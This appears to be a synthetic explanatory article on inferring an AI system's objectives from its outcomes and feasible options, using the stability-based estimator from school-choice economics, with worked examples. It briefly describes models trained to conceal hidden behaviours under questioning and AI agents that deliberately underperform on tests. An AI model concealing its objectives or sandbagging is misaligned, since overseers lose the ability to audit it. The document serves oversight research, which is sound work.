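# Inferring an AI system's objectives from its outcomes and feasible options when its self-reports may be untruthful

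## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Preference estimation, a part of empirical economics, infers what people want from what they do. One of its methods, the stability-based estimator, comes from the study of school admissions. It infers applicants' preferences from the schools where they ended up and the schools that would have taken them, without assuming that they submitted honest rankings. The method might help with a problem in AI safety, which is how to learn the objective of an AI system whose statements about itself may be false. An agent's objective here means whatever its choices tend to bring about. Economists represent it with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent would choose over others. Saying that an agent "prefers" an outcome therefore describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about feelings.

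An AI system can misreport its objectives without trying to deceive anyone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that language models struggled to describe the objective that best explained their own decisions. Deliberate concealment is the harder case. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of language models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. Its designers wanted models that resist direct questioning, because a model that readily admits its hidden behaviour is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals it. In an earlier exercise, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model, and one of the four teams that searched for it with auditing tools failed to find it.

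An observer can collect three kinds of data about such an agent: statements, submitted rankings, and outcomes together with the options that were available. Statements are the easiest to collect, but the agent usually faces no consequences for a false one. A submitted ranking is also a self-report, but some procedure acts on it, so a false ranking can lose the agent an option it would have chosen. With outcomes, the observer needs to know the available options as well as the result. For example, if someone eats every night at the only restaurant in town, that doesn't show they like its food, because they had no other restaurant to choose.

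### Agents, places and priorities

The method needs a setting in which options are scarce and known rules determine who gets them, which economists call an assignment problem. Agents have preferences over a set of options, each with a limited number of places. Each agent also has a score at each option, called its priority, which determines its rank there. At a school, priority may reflect exam results, distance from home or a sibling already enrolled. Each agent submits a rank-order list, which gives the options it requests in order. A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns the lists and priorities into an assignment, giving each agent at most one option and overfilling none. The option an agent receives is its realised assignment.

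Most school systems with centralised choice use a mechanism called deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every agent first applies to the top option on its list. An option with more applicants than places provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others. Rejected agents apply to the next option on their lists, where they compete on equal terms with the agents already holding places. When a round produces no rejections, the procedure stops and the provisional places become final.

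The handbook chapter *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives an example with three agents and three options that have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's preferences | b | a | c |
| Agent 2's preferences | a | b | c |
| Agent 3's preferences | a | b | c |
| Priority order at a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Priority order at b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Priority order at c | 1 | 2 | 3 |

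If all three submit their true preferences, agent 1 applies to b, and agents 2 and 3 apply to a. Agent 3 has higher priority at a, so agent 2 is rejected and applies to b, where it displaces agent 1. Agent 1 then applies to a and displaces agent 3. Agent 3 applies to b, is rejected in favor of agent 2, and gets c. The final assignment is agent 1 at a, agent 2 at b and agent 3 at c.

Agents 1 and 2 would each rather have the other's place. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because agent 3 also wants place a and has a better claim to it than agent 2.

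### Cutoffs, feasible sets and stable outcomes

The formal definitions come from *Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2019), which develops the theory behind the estimator. Each option *s* has a cutoff, *P*(*s*). If the option is full, the cutoff is the lowest priority among the agents it admitted. If places remain, the cutoff is zero. Option *s* is feasible for agent *i* if the agent's priority there, *e*(*i*, *s*), is at least *P*(*s*). The agent's feasible set contains all such options.

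An outcome is stable when every agent has its favourite option from its feasible set. Equivalently, an outcome is stable when it has no blocking pairs. An agent and an option form a blocking pair if the agent prefers that option to the one it received, and the option either has an empty place or has admitted an agent with lower priority.

An assignment is "stable" here if all agents get the best option open to them. Stable assignments can therefore differ from year to year, and an assignment that repeats every year may never be stable.

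In the three-agent example, agent 1's feasible set is {a, c}. It received a, so an observer who assumes stability can conclude that it prefers a to c. The observer cannot infer how agent 1 ranks b, which is actually its first choice, because agent 2 had the stronger claim to b. Agent 3 could only have had c, so the observer learns nothing about its preferences from its outcome.

Che and colleagues also describe a larger case in which four schools rank applicants by one common score. The cutoffs at schools a, b, c and d are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A student with a score of 0.7 could have entered a, b or c, and got b. If the assignment is stable, she prefers b to both a and c. The observer does not learn how she ranks a against c, or how she ranks d against any of the others.

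This reasoning does not use her rank-order list, but the list still shaped the outcome. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) explains that an applicant receives the feasible option ranked highest on the submitted list. In its example, programmes 4, 5 and 6 are feasible for an applicant. A list of 2, 3, 4, 5 leads to programme 4. A list with only programme 2 leads to no place, and an observer who assumed stability would then infer that the applicant prefers no place to programmes 4, 5 and 6. That may be true, or the applicant may have misjudged the chances of getting into programme 2. The estimator therefore still depends on an assumption about behaviour, though a weaker one than truthful ranking. Agents may misreport in any way that does not lose them a feasible option they would have preferred.

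### From applicants to AI agents

In the AI version, the agent is a model or one running copy of it. The options are tasks, computing resources, tools or partners to work with. The priority is whatever determines access to them, such as a competence score, a permission level, a position in a queue or a lottery number. Researchers have already built settings that include some of these elements.

*Islands of Stability* (2026) treats assigning tasks to language models as a matching market. Models and tasks rank each other by a shared measure of compatibility, so there is only one stable matching, and the Gale–Shapley procedure finds it. The "preferences" in this market are measures of competence, so the matching gives no information about the models' own objectives.

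In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also use tasks as the options. They offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and had each model carry out, or at least begin, the one it picked. These choices do bear on the models' own dispositions. However, the feasible options are always the two tasks the experimenters offer, since no rival can take one away and there is no cutoff to meet.

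*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives an example of competition for places. Sixteen copies of one model each had a job to complete before a deadline. In every round, each copy could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could normally process six jobs per round and server B two. When a server received more jobs than it could process, a lottery decided which ones it took. The servers are the options, their capacities are the places, and the lottery number is the priority.

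One part of the experiment shows how the stability assumption can mislead. Server A had broken down and recovered, and the nine copies that still had jobs saw a record of a successful request there. In all 24 trials of this kind with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine copies chose A. Six jobs went through, three missed the deadline, and server B was unused. B had a cutoff of zero, so it was feasible for each of the three copies that failed. An observer who assumed the outcome was stable would conclude that those copies preferred missing the deadline to using B, although their instructions were to get the job done. The outcome was not stable, even though it was the same in every trial.

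An option can be feasible even when an agent has no reason to think it is. Ezaki and colleagues recorded 1,152 decisions by two models after server A had recovered but a delayed status report still listed its capacity as zero. The instructions did not explain that A might recover, and none of the decisions went to A. The feasible set is defined by the true cutoffs and would include A, but avoiding a server that the latest report lists as down is not evidence that a model dislikes it. *Choice via AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a related problem, in which an AI may misinterpret the menu it is choosing from. An observer of AI agents therefore needs to know both which options were open and what information each agent had about them.

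### Utility with a random part

No utility function that an observer can write down will fit every choice. Economists therefore use random utility, which treats an option's value to an agent as the sum of a systematic part, which depends on features the observer can record, and a random part. In school choice, the random part mostly represents tastes that the data do not capture. Two students with the same grades, family income and journey to school can still want different schools. Each applicant usually goes through the process once, and the estimate describes how tastes vary across a population.

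A language model allows something that no applicant does, since an observer can put the same menu to it a thousand times. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that for a one-token answer, such as "A" or "B", random utility describes the model's choice rule exactly. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) Before each token the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling rule converts these scores into probabilities:

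*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*(*i*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*u*(*j*)/*τ*)

Here *u*(*i*) is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *τ* is the temperature, an adjustable setting. We get the same probabilities if we draw an independent random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, multiply it by *τ*, add it to the token's logit, and take the token with the highest total. So the logits are the systematic part of utility, and the temperature sets the size of the random part. If A and B are the only possible tokens and A's logit is higher by 1, the model will choose A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5.

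With open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, researchers can read the logits directly. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated samples, as they would with human subjects. An agent that reasons at length before it acts is further from the exact case, because it makes many random draws before reaching one decision. Its choice frequencies are still usable data, but the logits of its final token no longer capture all the randomness in its choice.

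At a temperature of zero, almost all the sampling noise disappears, so the random part needs another interpretation. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates one model's willingness to pay from its choices, treats the random part as unrecorded differences between the cases the model faced.

These readings affect what an estimate describes. Ezaki and colleagues note that copies of a model choose with the same probabilities when they receive the same input. The choices of sixteen copies facing the same menu are therefore sixteen draws from one utility function. In this respect, a model is easier to study than the students in a school district, who each have their own utility function.

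Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and that adding a plainly inferior third asset could change the strength of preference between the other two. The order of preference was less affected than its strength. These effects are a problem for the stability-based estimator, which pools choices from many feasible sets and assumes that an option's value does not depend on what else is available.

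### The state of direct application

Che and colleagues list applications of the estimator only in education and childcare, including school choice in Paris, Ghana and Mexico City, college admissions in Chile and Denmark, nursery places in Japan and teaching posts in France. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the estimator to an AI system's objectives.

Several studies address closely related questions. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, placed language-model agents in matching markets, some of which used deferred acceptance. They measured how stable and efficient the outcomes were and how often the agents reported truthfully. This tested the mechanisms but did not examine the agents' own objectives.

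Yamin and colleagues come closest to a direct application. They gave AI models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They fitted a random utility model to these decisions to estimate how heavily each AI model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The same three actions were available in every case, and no other agent competed for them, so the study needed no cutoffs.

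Yamin and colleagues' method did require information about what the models believed. A model that rules out an illness may give little weight to missing one, or may consider the illness very unlikely, and the decision alone does not show which. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability that the patient was ill, so a method meant to check self-reports relied on one. The results did not change significantly when they elicited the probabilities in other ways. Matching data would remove only part of the need to know an agent's beliefs. If the outcome is stable, the observer does not have to know what an agent believed about its chances of admission, but what it believed each option would bring still matters.

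## From assignments and feasible sets to an estimated objective

If an outcome is stable, each agent has the option it would have picked from its feasible set. Fack and colleagues use this to turn an assignment problem into a standard discrete-choice problem, in which economists estimate utilities from the options people pick. Unusually, the feasible set differs from agent to agent. The observer needs to know who got what, how many places each option had and how each option ranked the agents.

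### From cutoffs to choice probabilities

The observer starts by computing each option's cutoff from the assignment. Comparing each agent's priorities with the cutoffs then gives that agent's feasible set.

Che and colleagues give an example with four schools, a, b, c and d, whose cutoffs are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One student's priorities at these schools are 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. She meets the cutoffs at a and c but not at b and d, so her feasible set is {a, c}. She qualifies for c despite missing the lower cutoff at b because her priority differs between schools. She ended up at c, and the observer treats this as a choice of c over a.

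The next step is to write down a utility function with unknown parameters. The utility of option *s* to agent *i* is

*u*(*i*, *s*) = *V*(*i*, *s*) + *ε*(*i*, *s*)

As before, *V* is the systematic part and *ε* the random part, which here stands for hidden tastes. *V* combines recorded features, such as a school's distance from the student's home and the test scores of its pupils, with the unknown parameters. Fack and colleagues assume that the hidden tastes are independent across students and schools and follow a Gumbel distribution, the one that also reproduces a language model's sampling rule. The probability that agent *i* ends up with option *s* is then

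*P*(*i* gets *s*) = exp(*V*(*i*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*V*(*i*, *t*))

where the sum runs over the options *t* in agent *i*'s feasible set. Economists call this a conditional logit. For the student at school c, the probability is exp(*V*(c)) / (exp(*V*(a)) + exp(*V*(c))). Schools b and d do not appear in it.

The formula assumes that agents care only about their own assignment. If a student wants a school because her friends are going there, or because it is hard to get into, the model is wrong for her. The same would be true of an AI agent that favoured a tool because few other agents had access to it.

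### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of all the observed assignments together, given some values of the parameters. Taking logarithms turns the product over agents into a sum:

ln *L* = Σ [ *V*(*i*, *μ*(*i*)) − ln Σ exp(*V*(*i*, *t*)) ]

The outer sum runs over agents, *μ*(*i*) is agent *i*'s realised assignment, and the inner sum again runs over the agent's feasible set. The estimates are the parameter values that maximise ln *L*, and standard statistical software can find them.

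Raising an option's utility increases the first term for every agent who got that option. It also increases the second term, which reduces the fit, for every agent who could have had it. If each option has its own utility parameter, the two effects balance when the number of agents predicted to get each option equals the number who got it.

An agent with only one feasible option adds nothing to the estimate, because its two terms cancel. Fack, Grenet and He (2018) point out in *Online Appendix to Beyond Truth-Telling* that only students with at least two feasible schools contribute. A large dataset can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests if many agents have only one feasible option.

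Popular schools tend to have high cutoffs, so the cutoffs also carry some information about tastes. This likelihood does not use that information. Fack and colleagues tried a version that did, and their results barely changed.

### Why only differences in utility are recovered

Adding 5 to the utility of every option multiplies the numerator and denominator of the choice probability by exp(5), so the probability stays the same. No amount of data can determine the absolute level of utility. The usual solution is to set one option's utility to zero and measure the others relative to it. An estimate can show that an agent favours a over b, but not whether it would rather have neither, unless "neither" was one of the options.

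The unit of utility is arbitrary too. If we double both the systematic and random parts of utility, every agent still makes the same choices. The observer has to fix the unit by setting either the spread of the random part or the effect of one recorded feature.

In their study of 11 high schools in southern Paris, Fack and colleagues assumed that each kilometre of travel lowered a student's utility by 1, and they set the value of School 1, the least selective, to zero. They estimated the value of School 11, which had the highest cutoff, at 7.28. For a student with median test scores and the other reference characteristics, going to School 11 instead of School 1 was therefore worth about 7.3 kilometres of extra travel. Che and colleagues warn against using such figures to compare how much different people gain, because people cannot transfer distance to one another.

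When a language model answers with a single token and the spread of the random part is fixed, the estimated difference between two options is the difference in their logits divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the estimate, even though the logits are unchanged. An observer who finds a difference of 1.1 for one model and 0.55 for another therefore cannot conclude that the first model's preference is twice as strong.

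### An invented example with 300 episodes

Suppose a model competes with other agents for three tasks, a, b and c. Its self-report ranks c first, b second and a third. An observer records 300 episodes and uses the cutoffs to work out which tasks were feasible for the model in each one. All the numbers are invented.

| Feasible tasks | Episodes | Ended with a | Ended with b | Ended with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
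| a and b | 200 | 150 | 50 | not open |
| b and c | 100 | not open | 50 | 50 |

We set the utility of b to zero and the spread of the random part to its standard value. The log-likelihood is

ln *L* = 150 *V*(a) − 200 ln(exp(*V*(a)) + 1) + 50 *V*(c) − 100 ln(1 + exp(*V*(c)))

At the maximum, the predicted share of a in the first 200 episodes equals the actual share of 75%. This requires exp(*V*(a)) = 3, so *V*(a) = ln 3 = 1.10. In the other 100 episodes b and c have equal shares, so *V*(c) = 0. The estimated utility of a is therefore 1.10 higher than that of b, and b and c have the same estimated utility.

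The model said that it prefers c to b and b to a. If we force the utilities to follow that order, allowing ties, the best fit makes all three equal. The log-likelihood falls from −181.8 to −207.9, so the 300 outcomes are over 200 billion times less probable. All of the evidence against the stated order comes from the episodes with a and b. The outcomes are consistent with the model's claim to prefer c to b, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two utilities runs from −0.39 to 0.39.

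The model never had a and c open at the same time, but the two can still be compared through b, which appeared alongside each. The fit implies that if all three tasks were open, the model would end up with a in 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 60% of episodes, or about 51% to 69% allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The observer can check this by running episodes with all three tasks open. If the share fell well outside that range, at least one assumption would be wrong. For example, the outcomes might not have been stable, or a task's value might depend on which others are available, as Buchanan and Foster found for some choices between assets.

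Now suppose the observer wrongly assumes that all three tasks were open in every episode. The totals are 150 for a, 100 for b and 50 for c. The fit gives a minus b as ln(150/100) = 0.41 and b minus c as ln(100/50) = 0.69. Task c seems clearly worse than b, but only because it was closed in 200 of the 300 episodes. The mistaken fit also reproduces the three totals exactly, so the totals alone would not reveal the error. However, it gives a different prediction for episodes with all three tasks open, with a coming up 50% of the time. Telling 50% from 60% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 200 such episodes.

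### The two exogeneity assumptions

Knowing the menus is necessary but not sufficient. The logit formula also requires that an agent's menu has nothing to do with its hidden tastes. Fack and colleagues state this as two assumptions:

- **Exogeneity of priority:** given the recorded features, an agent's priorities are independent of its hidden tastes.
- **Exogeneity of the feasible set:** given the recorded features, the set of options open to an agent is independent of its hidden tastes.

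Exogeneity of priority lets the observer learn about agents with few options from agents with many. A student with low marks may have had no selective schools open to her, so her outcome gives no information about how she ranks them. The observer estimates her ranking from students with higher marks who otherwise have the same recorded features. If those students have a stronger hidden taste for demanding schools, the estimate will be wrong for her. The assumption also rules out students who deliberately do badly in an exam, and would rule out AI agents that deliberately do badly on a test to avoid a task.

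In Paris, the schools ranked students by their grades in the last year of middle school. Fack and colleagues also had each student's scores in a separate national exam, which the schools did not use for admission. This let them control for ability and assume that, among students of equal ability, grades affected which schools were open to them but not which schools they wanted. Low-income students also received a bonus large enough to put them well above every cutoff, so some students with weak grades had all 11 schools open to them. Their choices help in estimating what other students with weak grades wanted, but only if the two groups have similar tastes after controlling for the recorded features.

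The need for exogeneity of the feasible set is easiest to see in a small market. Fack and colleagues' appendix has an example with three students and three schools that have one place each. The students' priorities are:

| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Student 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Student 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

All three students prefer School 1 to School 2 to School 3, and they submit truthful lists. Deferred acceptance assigns student 1 to School 1, student 2 to School 2 and student 3 to School 3. The cutoffs at Schools 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, so student 1 could have attended School 1 or School 3, but not School 2.

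Now suppose student 1 likes School 2 best instead. She applies there, and student 2 gets School 1. The cutoff at School 2 drops to 0.5, which student 1 meets, and all three schools are now feasible for her. So School 2 is feasible for student 1 only when she prefers it to School 1. An observer who watched this market many times as her tastes varied would see her choose School 2 whenever both schools were feasible, and would wrongly conclude that she always prefers School 2.

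Agents can affect cutoffs without causing this problem. Suppose every school ranks students by the same exam score. A student who takes the last place at a school sets its cutoff at her own score. If she goes elsewhere, the cutoff may fall, but she qualifies for the school either way. Her feasible set depends only on the choices of students with higher scores. As long as their hidden tastes are independent of hers, the assumption holds even in a small market.

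When schools rank students differently, a student's tastes have little effect on her own menu if the market is large, because a single student has very little effect on any cutoff. Fack and colleagues rely on this argument for markets with many students and many places at each school.

### What identification requires

A utility function is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would single it out. In the invented example, the 100 episodes with b and c identify the utility of c. Without them, any value of *V*(c) would fit equally well.

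The menus also have to overlap. Suppose the model had only ever faced {a, b} and {c, d}. The observer could estimate the difference in utility between a and b, and between c and d, but could not compare a with c, because adding the same number to the utilities of c and d would leave the likelihood unchanged. Recorded features can sometimes fill this gap. For example, the observer can learn the effects of a task's length and difficulty from one menu and apply them to another, but only if the tasks do not differ in other ways that matter to the model.

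These calculations assume that the hidden tastes follow a Gumbel distribution. In 2018, Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini showed the conditions under which data can reveal the distribution of tastes without an assumption about its shape. Che and colleagues describe two sources of variation that make this possible.

One is variation in the menus of otherwise similar agents. For example, schools' capacities may change from year to year, which changes the options available to students for reasons unrelated to their tastes. In practice, the data often cover too few years, or too few types of priority, for this to be enough.

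The other is a recorded feature, usually distance to school, that shifts the utility of each option and is independent of hidden tastes. Suppose that 70% of students choose school a over school b when both are open and equally far away, and that 40% do so when a is two kilometres farther away than b. Then 30% of students prefer a by an amount worth between zero and two kilometres of travel. Repeating the comparison at many distances would trace out the whole distribution of tastes. The method fails if families move close to the schools they like, because distance then depends on hidden tastes.

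An experimenter working with AI agents could create both kinds of variation by setting each agent's priority by lottery and using a randomly chosen delay or charge in place of distance. The charge would help only if it affected the agent's choices. Che and colleagues explain that when applicants do not know their lottery numbers in advance, an observer should not simply apply the estimator to the cutoffs from one draw. That draw may have seemed very unlikely to an applicant, who may not have written the list with it in mind. The experimenter should therefore tell each agent its lottery number before it chooses.

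### Bias and precision

Rankings contain more information than outcomes. A truthful list of six schools gives the order of all 15 pairs, whereas an assignment only shows that the student prefers the assigned school to the other feasible ones. In Paris, 30% of the schools on an average student's list were infeasible, so the outcome gave no information about how the student ranked them.

Fack and colleagues measured how discarding the lists affected their estimates in simulations, where they knew the true utilities. In each of 500 simulated markets, 500 students competed for 475 places at six schools. In one version, all students ranked all six schools truthfully. In another, students could list only four schools and chose their lists strategically. Fack and colleagues estimated the students' preferences from the lists, assuming weak truth-telling, which means that students list their favourite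 schools in order and like every unlisted school less. They also made estimates from the assignments alone, assuming stability. The table shows the average estimate for four of the parameters, with its standard deviation across the simulated markets in brackets.

| | True value | Truthful lists: from lists | Truthful lists: from assignments | Capped lists: from lists | Capped lists: from assignments |
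|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 3 | 1.00 | 1.01 (0.16) | 1.05 (0.58) | −2.08 (0.14) | 1.05 (0.58) |
| School 6 | 2.50 | 2.52 (0.14) | 2.54 (0.45) | 0.23 (0.12) | 2.53 (0.45) |
| Student's ability × school's quality | 3.00 | 2.98 (0.66) | 2.96 (2.29) | 9.40 (0.64) | 2.97 (2.29) |
| Distance | −1.00 | −1.00 (0.08) | −1.01 (0.20) | −0.71 (0.08) | −1.01 (0.20) |

When everyone was truthful, both methods were right on average, but the estimates from assignments were less precise, with standard deviations 2.5 to 3.8 times larger across all the parameters. Standard deviations shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an observer using assignments would need roughly 6 to 14 times as many students to match the precision of the estimates from the lists.

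With capped lists, only 39% of students listed their four favourite schools in order. Many left out School 3, which was small and hard to get into. The list-based method treated these omissions as dislike and estimated that School 3 was much worse than the reference school, when it was better. The method's estimates had small standard deviations, so they looked precise, but its 95% confidence interval for School 3 did not contain the true value in any of the 500 markets. The intervals estimated from assignments contained it in 96% of them.

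More data would not have fixed the list-based estimates, since a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. These estimates can also be wrong without a strict limit on list length. In another version, students could list every school, but each one they listed after the first lowered their utility by a millionth of a unit. Although 79% of students were still weakly truthful, the list-based interval for School 3 contained the true value in only 23% of markets.

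These simulations were favourable to the stability-based estimator because nearly every student got her favourite feasible school and the researchers fitted the same form of utility function that had generated the data. The results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not whether outcomes are stable when reports are false.

Outcomes are also weak evidence about substitution, meaning where agents go when an option closes. The basic logit model assumes a particular pattern of substitution. In the invented example, the AI system picks a three times as often as b, and the logit predicts that this ratio will stay the same when c opens. If c were almost identical to a, it would probably take a larger share of a's episodes than of b's, and the ratio would fall. Economists can relax this assumption by letting the weight on each feature vary between agents, but this adds parameters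 to estimate. Che and colleagues note that the loss of information from ignoring lists is most serious in these flexible models.

The agent's utility for an option that is never feasible remains unknown, however large the sample is. This matters for AI safety because the options an observer most wants to know about may be ones no agent has been allowed to have, such as unrestricted internet access. The observer could try to predict the utility of such an option from its recorded features. But if the agent also cares about something that only this option offers, the observer cannot learn that from outcomes from other menus.

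### Sampling one model many times

When all the assignments come from one model instead of many people, the likelihood looks the same, but the estimates describe something else.

Suppose that when both a and b are feasible, 75% of outcomes are a and 25% are b. With students, perhaps three quarters of them always prefer a and the rest always prefer b. If each student appears only once, the data cannot distinguish this from a population in which every student chooses a with 75% probability. With a single model, the observer can distinguish the two cases by repeating the same episode. If the model picks a 75% of the time under identical conditions, its choices are random. If it always picks a in some episodes and always picks b in others, some difference between the episodes explains its choices, and the observer can look for it.

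Repeated sampling also makes exogeneity of priority easier to satisfy. In school data, the observer has to use high-priority students to learn about low-priority ones. An experimenter can instead randomly assign the same model a high or low priority in each episode.

Exogeneity of the feasible set can be harder to satisfy, because experiments with AI agents often use small markets. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, sixteen copies competed for eight places per round. Repeating such an experiment only adds more small markets, and in each one an agent's choice can still affect its own menu. Ranking the agents in one common order for all options would solve this if their hidden tastes were independent, but the tastes of copies of one model may not be. If an unrecorded detail of the prompt makes every copy lean towards option a in some episodes, that option will fill up early. Low-priority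 copies will then find it closed in the same episodes in which they would have chosen it.

The number of episodes can also overstate the amount of evidence. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for a minus b runs from 0.78 to 1.42 if the 200 episodes are independent. If they instead consist of 20 prompts with ten runs each, and the model always makes the same choice for a given prompt, the observer has only 20 independent observations, 15 of a and 5 of b. The interval then runs from 0.09 to 2.11, and narrowing it would require new prompts rather than further runs of the same ones.

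If the model ended up with a in all 200 episodes, the likelihood would keep rising as *V*(a) increased, so there would be no finite estimate. The observer would know that the model favours a over b but not by how much. To measure how much, an experimenter could make a less and less attractive, for example by adding a longer and longer delay, and record when the model starts to choose b.

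## Why outcomes can be stable when the reports are false

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the agents who submit lists, provided that they can list as many options as they like at no cost. Submitting its complete true ranking is then a weakly dominant strategy for each agent, meaning that no other list can get it a better outcome, though a false one may get it an equally good outcome.

Fack and colleagues illustrate this with two students and three schools that have one place each. Every school ranks student 1 above student 2. Student 1 likes School 1 best, then School 2, then School 3. Student 2 likes School 2 best, then School 1, then School 3. Both students know all of this.

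Student 1 gets School 1 with any list that puts it first, so she can order the other two schools as she likes or leave them out. Fack and colleagues call this "irrelevance at the bottom". Student 2 has no chance at School 1, because Student 1 always takes it. She can leave School 1 off her list and still get School 2. They call this "skipping the impossible".

Suppose student 2 lists School 2 and then School 3. An observer who assumes weak truth-telling concludes that she likes School 1 least, although it is her second choice. Schools 2 and 3 are feasible for her and she got School 2, so an observer who instead assumes the outcome is stable infers only that she prefers School 2 to School 3, which is true.

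### When truth-telling is the only equilibrium

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Fack and colleagues study equilibria in which each student knows her own preferences and priorities but only the overall distribution of other students'. They write *C*(*n*) for the cost of submitting a list of *n* schools, and prove that complete, truthful lists are the only equilibrium under two conditions:

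- Longer lists cost nothing, so *C*(*n*) = 0 for every *n*.
- The distribution of preferences and priorities has full support, which means that any combination of them could occur.

The proof goes through a student's list in order. There is some chance that she has the highest priority at every school. She would then get whichever school she listed first, so her first entry has to be her true favourite. There is also some chance that she has the lowest priority at her favourite school and the highest everywhere else, and that all the other students want her favourite too. She would then get her second entry, so that entry has to be her true second choice. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the list.

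These events may be extremely unlikely, in which case the incentive to be truthful is extremely weak. Fack and colleagues show that if listing more schools takes any money or effort, however little, a complete truthful list is not the best choice for some students. Hungary, for example, charged applicants about ten euros for each programme after the third. A cap on the length of lists works like an infinite fee for longer ones. Even without a fee or a cap, ranking many schools takes effort.

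Full support is also a strong condition when students know their exam scores and last year's cutoffs. A student with low marks can be nearly certain that the most selective school will reject her. The condition is more plausible when a lottery decides priority after students submit their lists.

Students who avoid weakly dominated strategies still rank the schools they list in their true order of preference. They may leave some schools out, but they gain nothing by reversing two that they list.

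### When a false list costs an agent a better option

A student who lists schools in their true order can miss a better feasible school only by leaving it out. If she had listed it, she would have applied there before any school she liked less, and her priority would have been high enough to keep the place. So under weak truth-telling, every student who gets a place gets her favourite feasible school, and only students without a place can make the outcome unstable.

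Students who skip schools for strategic reasons can make a worse mistake. A student decides which schools to leave out before she knows the cutoffs, but the stability test uses the resulting cutoffs. If she omits a school because she expects it to reject her, and its cutoff turns out to be low, she has missed a place she could have had.

The appendix by Fack and colleagues shows how the cost of listing a school limits this risk. Suppose a student has listed *n* schools and left out school *s*. Let *B* be the probability that *s* turns out to be feasible while every listed school she likes better is closed to her. Let *u*(*s*) be the utility of *s* and *u*(*t*) the utility of the best school on her list that she likes less than *s*. Adding *s* would then gain her at least *B* × (*u*(*s*) − *u*(*t*)). If leaving it out was the best choice, this gain cannot exceed the cost of one more entry:

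*B* × (*u*(*s*) − *u*(*t*)) ≤ *C*(*n* + 1) − *C*(*n*)

For example, if adding another entry lowers a student's utility by 0.01 and *s* is worth 0.5 more than *t*, *B* can be at most 2%. The inequality does not limit *B* for a student who has reached a cap, because that student cannot add another entry. With capped lists, stability has to come from cutoffs that students can predict.

### Why cutoffs become predictable in large markets

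Fack and colleagues consider a series of markets with more and more students, where the number of schools stays the same and the number of places grows in proportion to the number of students. As the market grows, each school's cutoff settles towards a fixed value, for much the same reason that the share of heads settles towards one half over many coin tosses. Under some further conditions, the typical random variation in a cutoff shrinks with the square root of the number of students, so four times as many students would halve it.

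Predictable cutoffs lead to stability through a proof by contradiction. Suppose that, however large the market became, a fixed share of students kept missing a feasible school that they liked better than their own by at least some amount *ξ*, with utilities running from 0 to 1. Take one of these students. She could replace the school she expects to get with the better one, without making her list any longer. In a large enough market the cutoffs are so predictable that the better school would admit her with a probability of at least 1 − *φ*, where *φ* is as small as we like. Her expected gain would be at least

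(1 − *φ*)*ξ* − *φ*

If *ξ* is 0.1, this is positive whenever *φ* is below about 9%. She would then change her list, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The argument works with capped lists because she swaps one school for another.

The conclusion is called asymptotic stability. If *μ*(*i*) is the school that student *i* gets, then as the number of students grows,

share of students for whom *μ*(*i*) is the favourite school in *i*'s feasible set → 1

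The result depends on several assumptions:

- Students' preferences and priorities are independent draws from one distribution.
- Each student knows her own priorities when she submits her list, and cares only about her own assignment and the cost of the list.
- Students choose the lists that are best for them, given how others behave.
- In the limit, with a continuous mass of students, there is only one stable outcome and every equilibrium leads to it. If there is a unique stable outcome, it is enough that listing a second school costs something, or that all schools rank students by one common score.
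- As the market grows, fewer and fewer students need to change their strategies.

Asymptotic stability concerns the share of students who get their favourite feasible school, and does not imply that a large market is likely to be exactly stable. If 0.1% of 100,000 students miss a better feasible school, the outcome is unstable for 100 of them. Fack and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge on the true values as the market grows, because the share of students whose choices are misinterpreted goes to zero.

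The theory does not give the number of students needed, because the speed of convergence depends on constants that vary from market to market. In Fack and colleagues' simulations, 500 students were enough for nearly all of them to get their favourite feasible school, even when the length of their lists was capped.

Lists can contain very little information in such a market. Fack and colleagues show that if listing a second school takes any effort or money, a large enough market has an equilibrium in which every student lists only the school she expects to get. The outcome is close to stable, but an observer who assumed weak truth-telling would think every student had listed her favourite school.

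### Equilibria that allow mistakes

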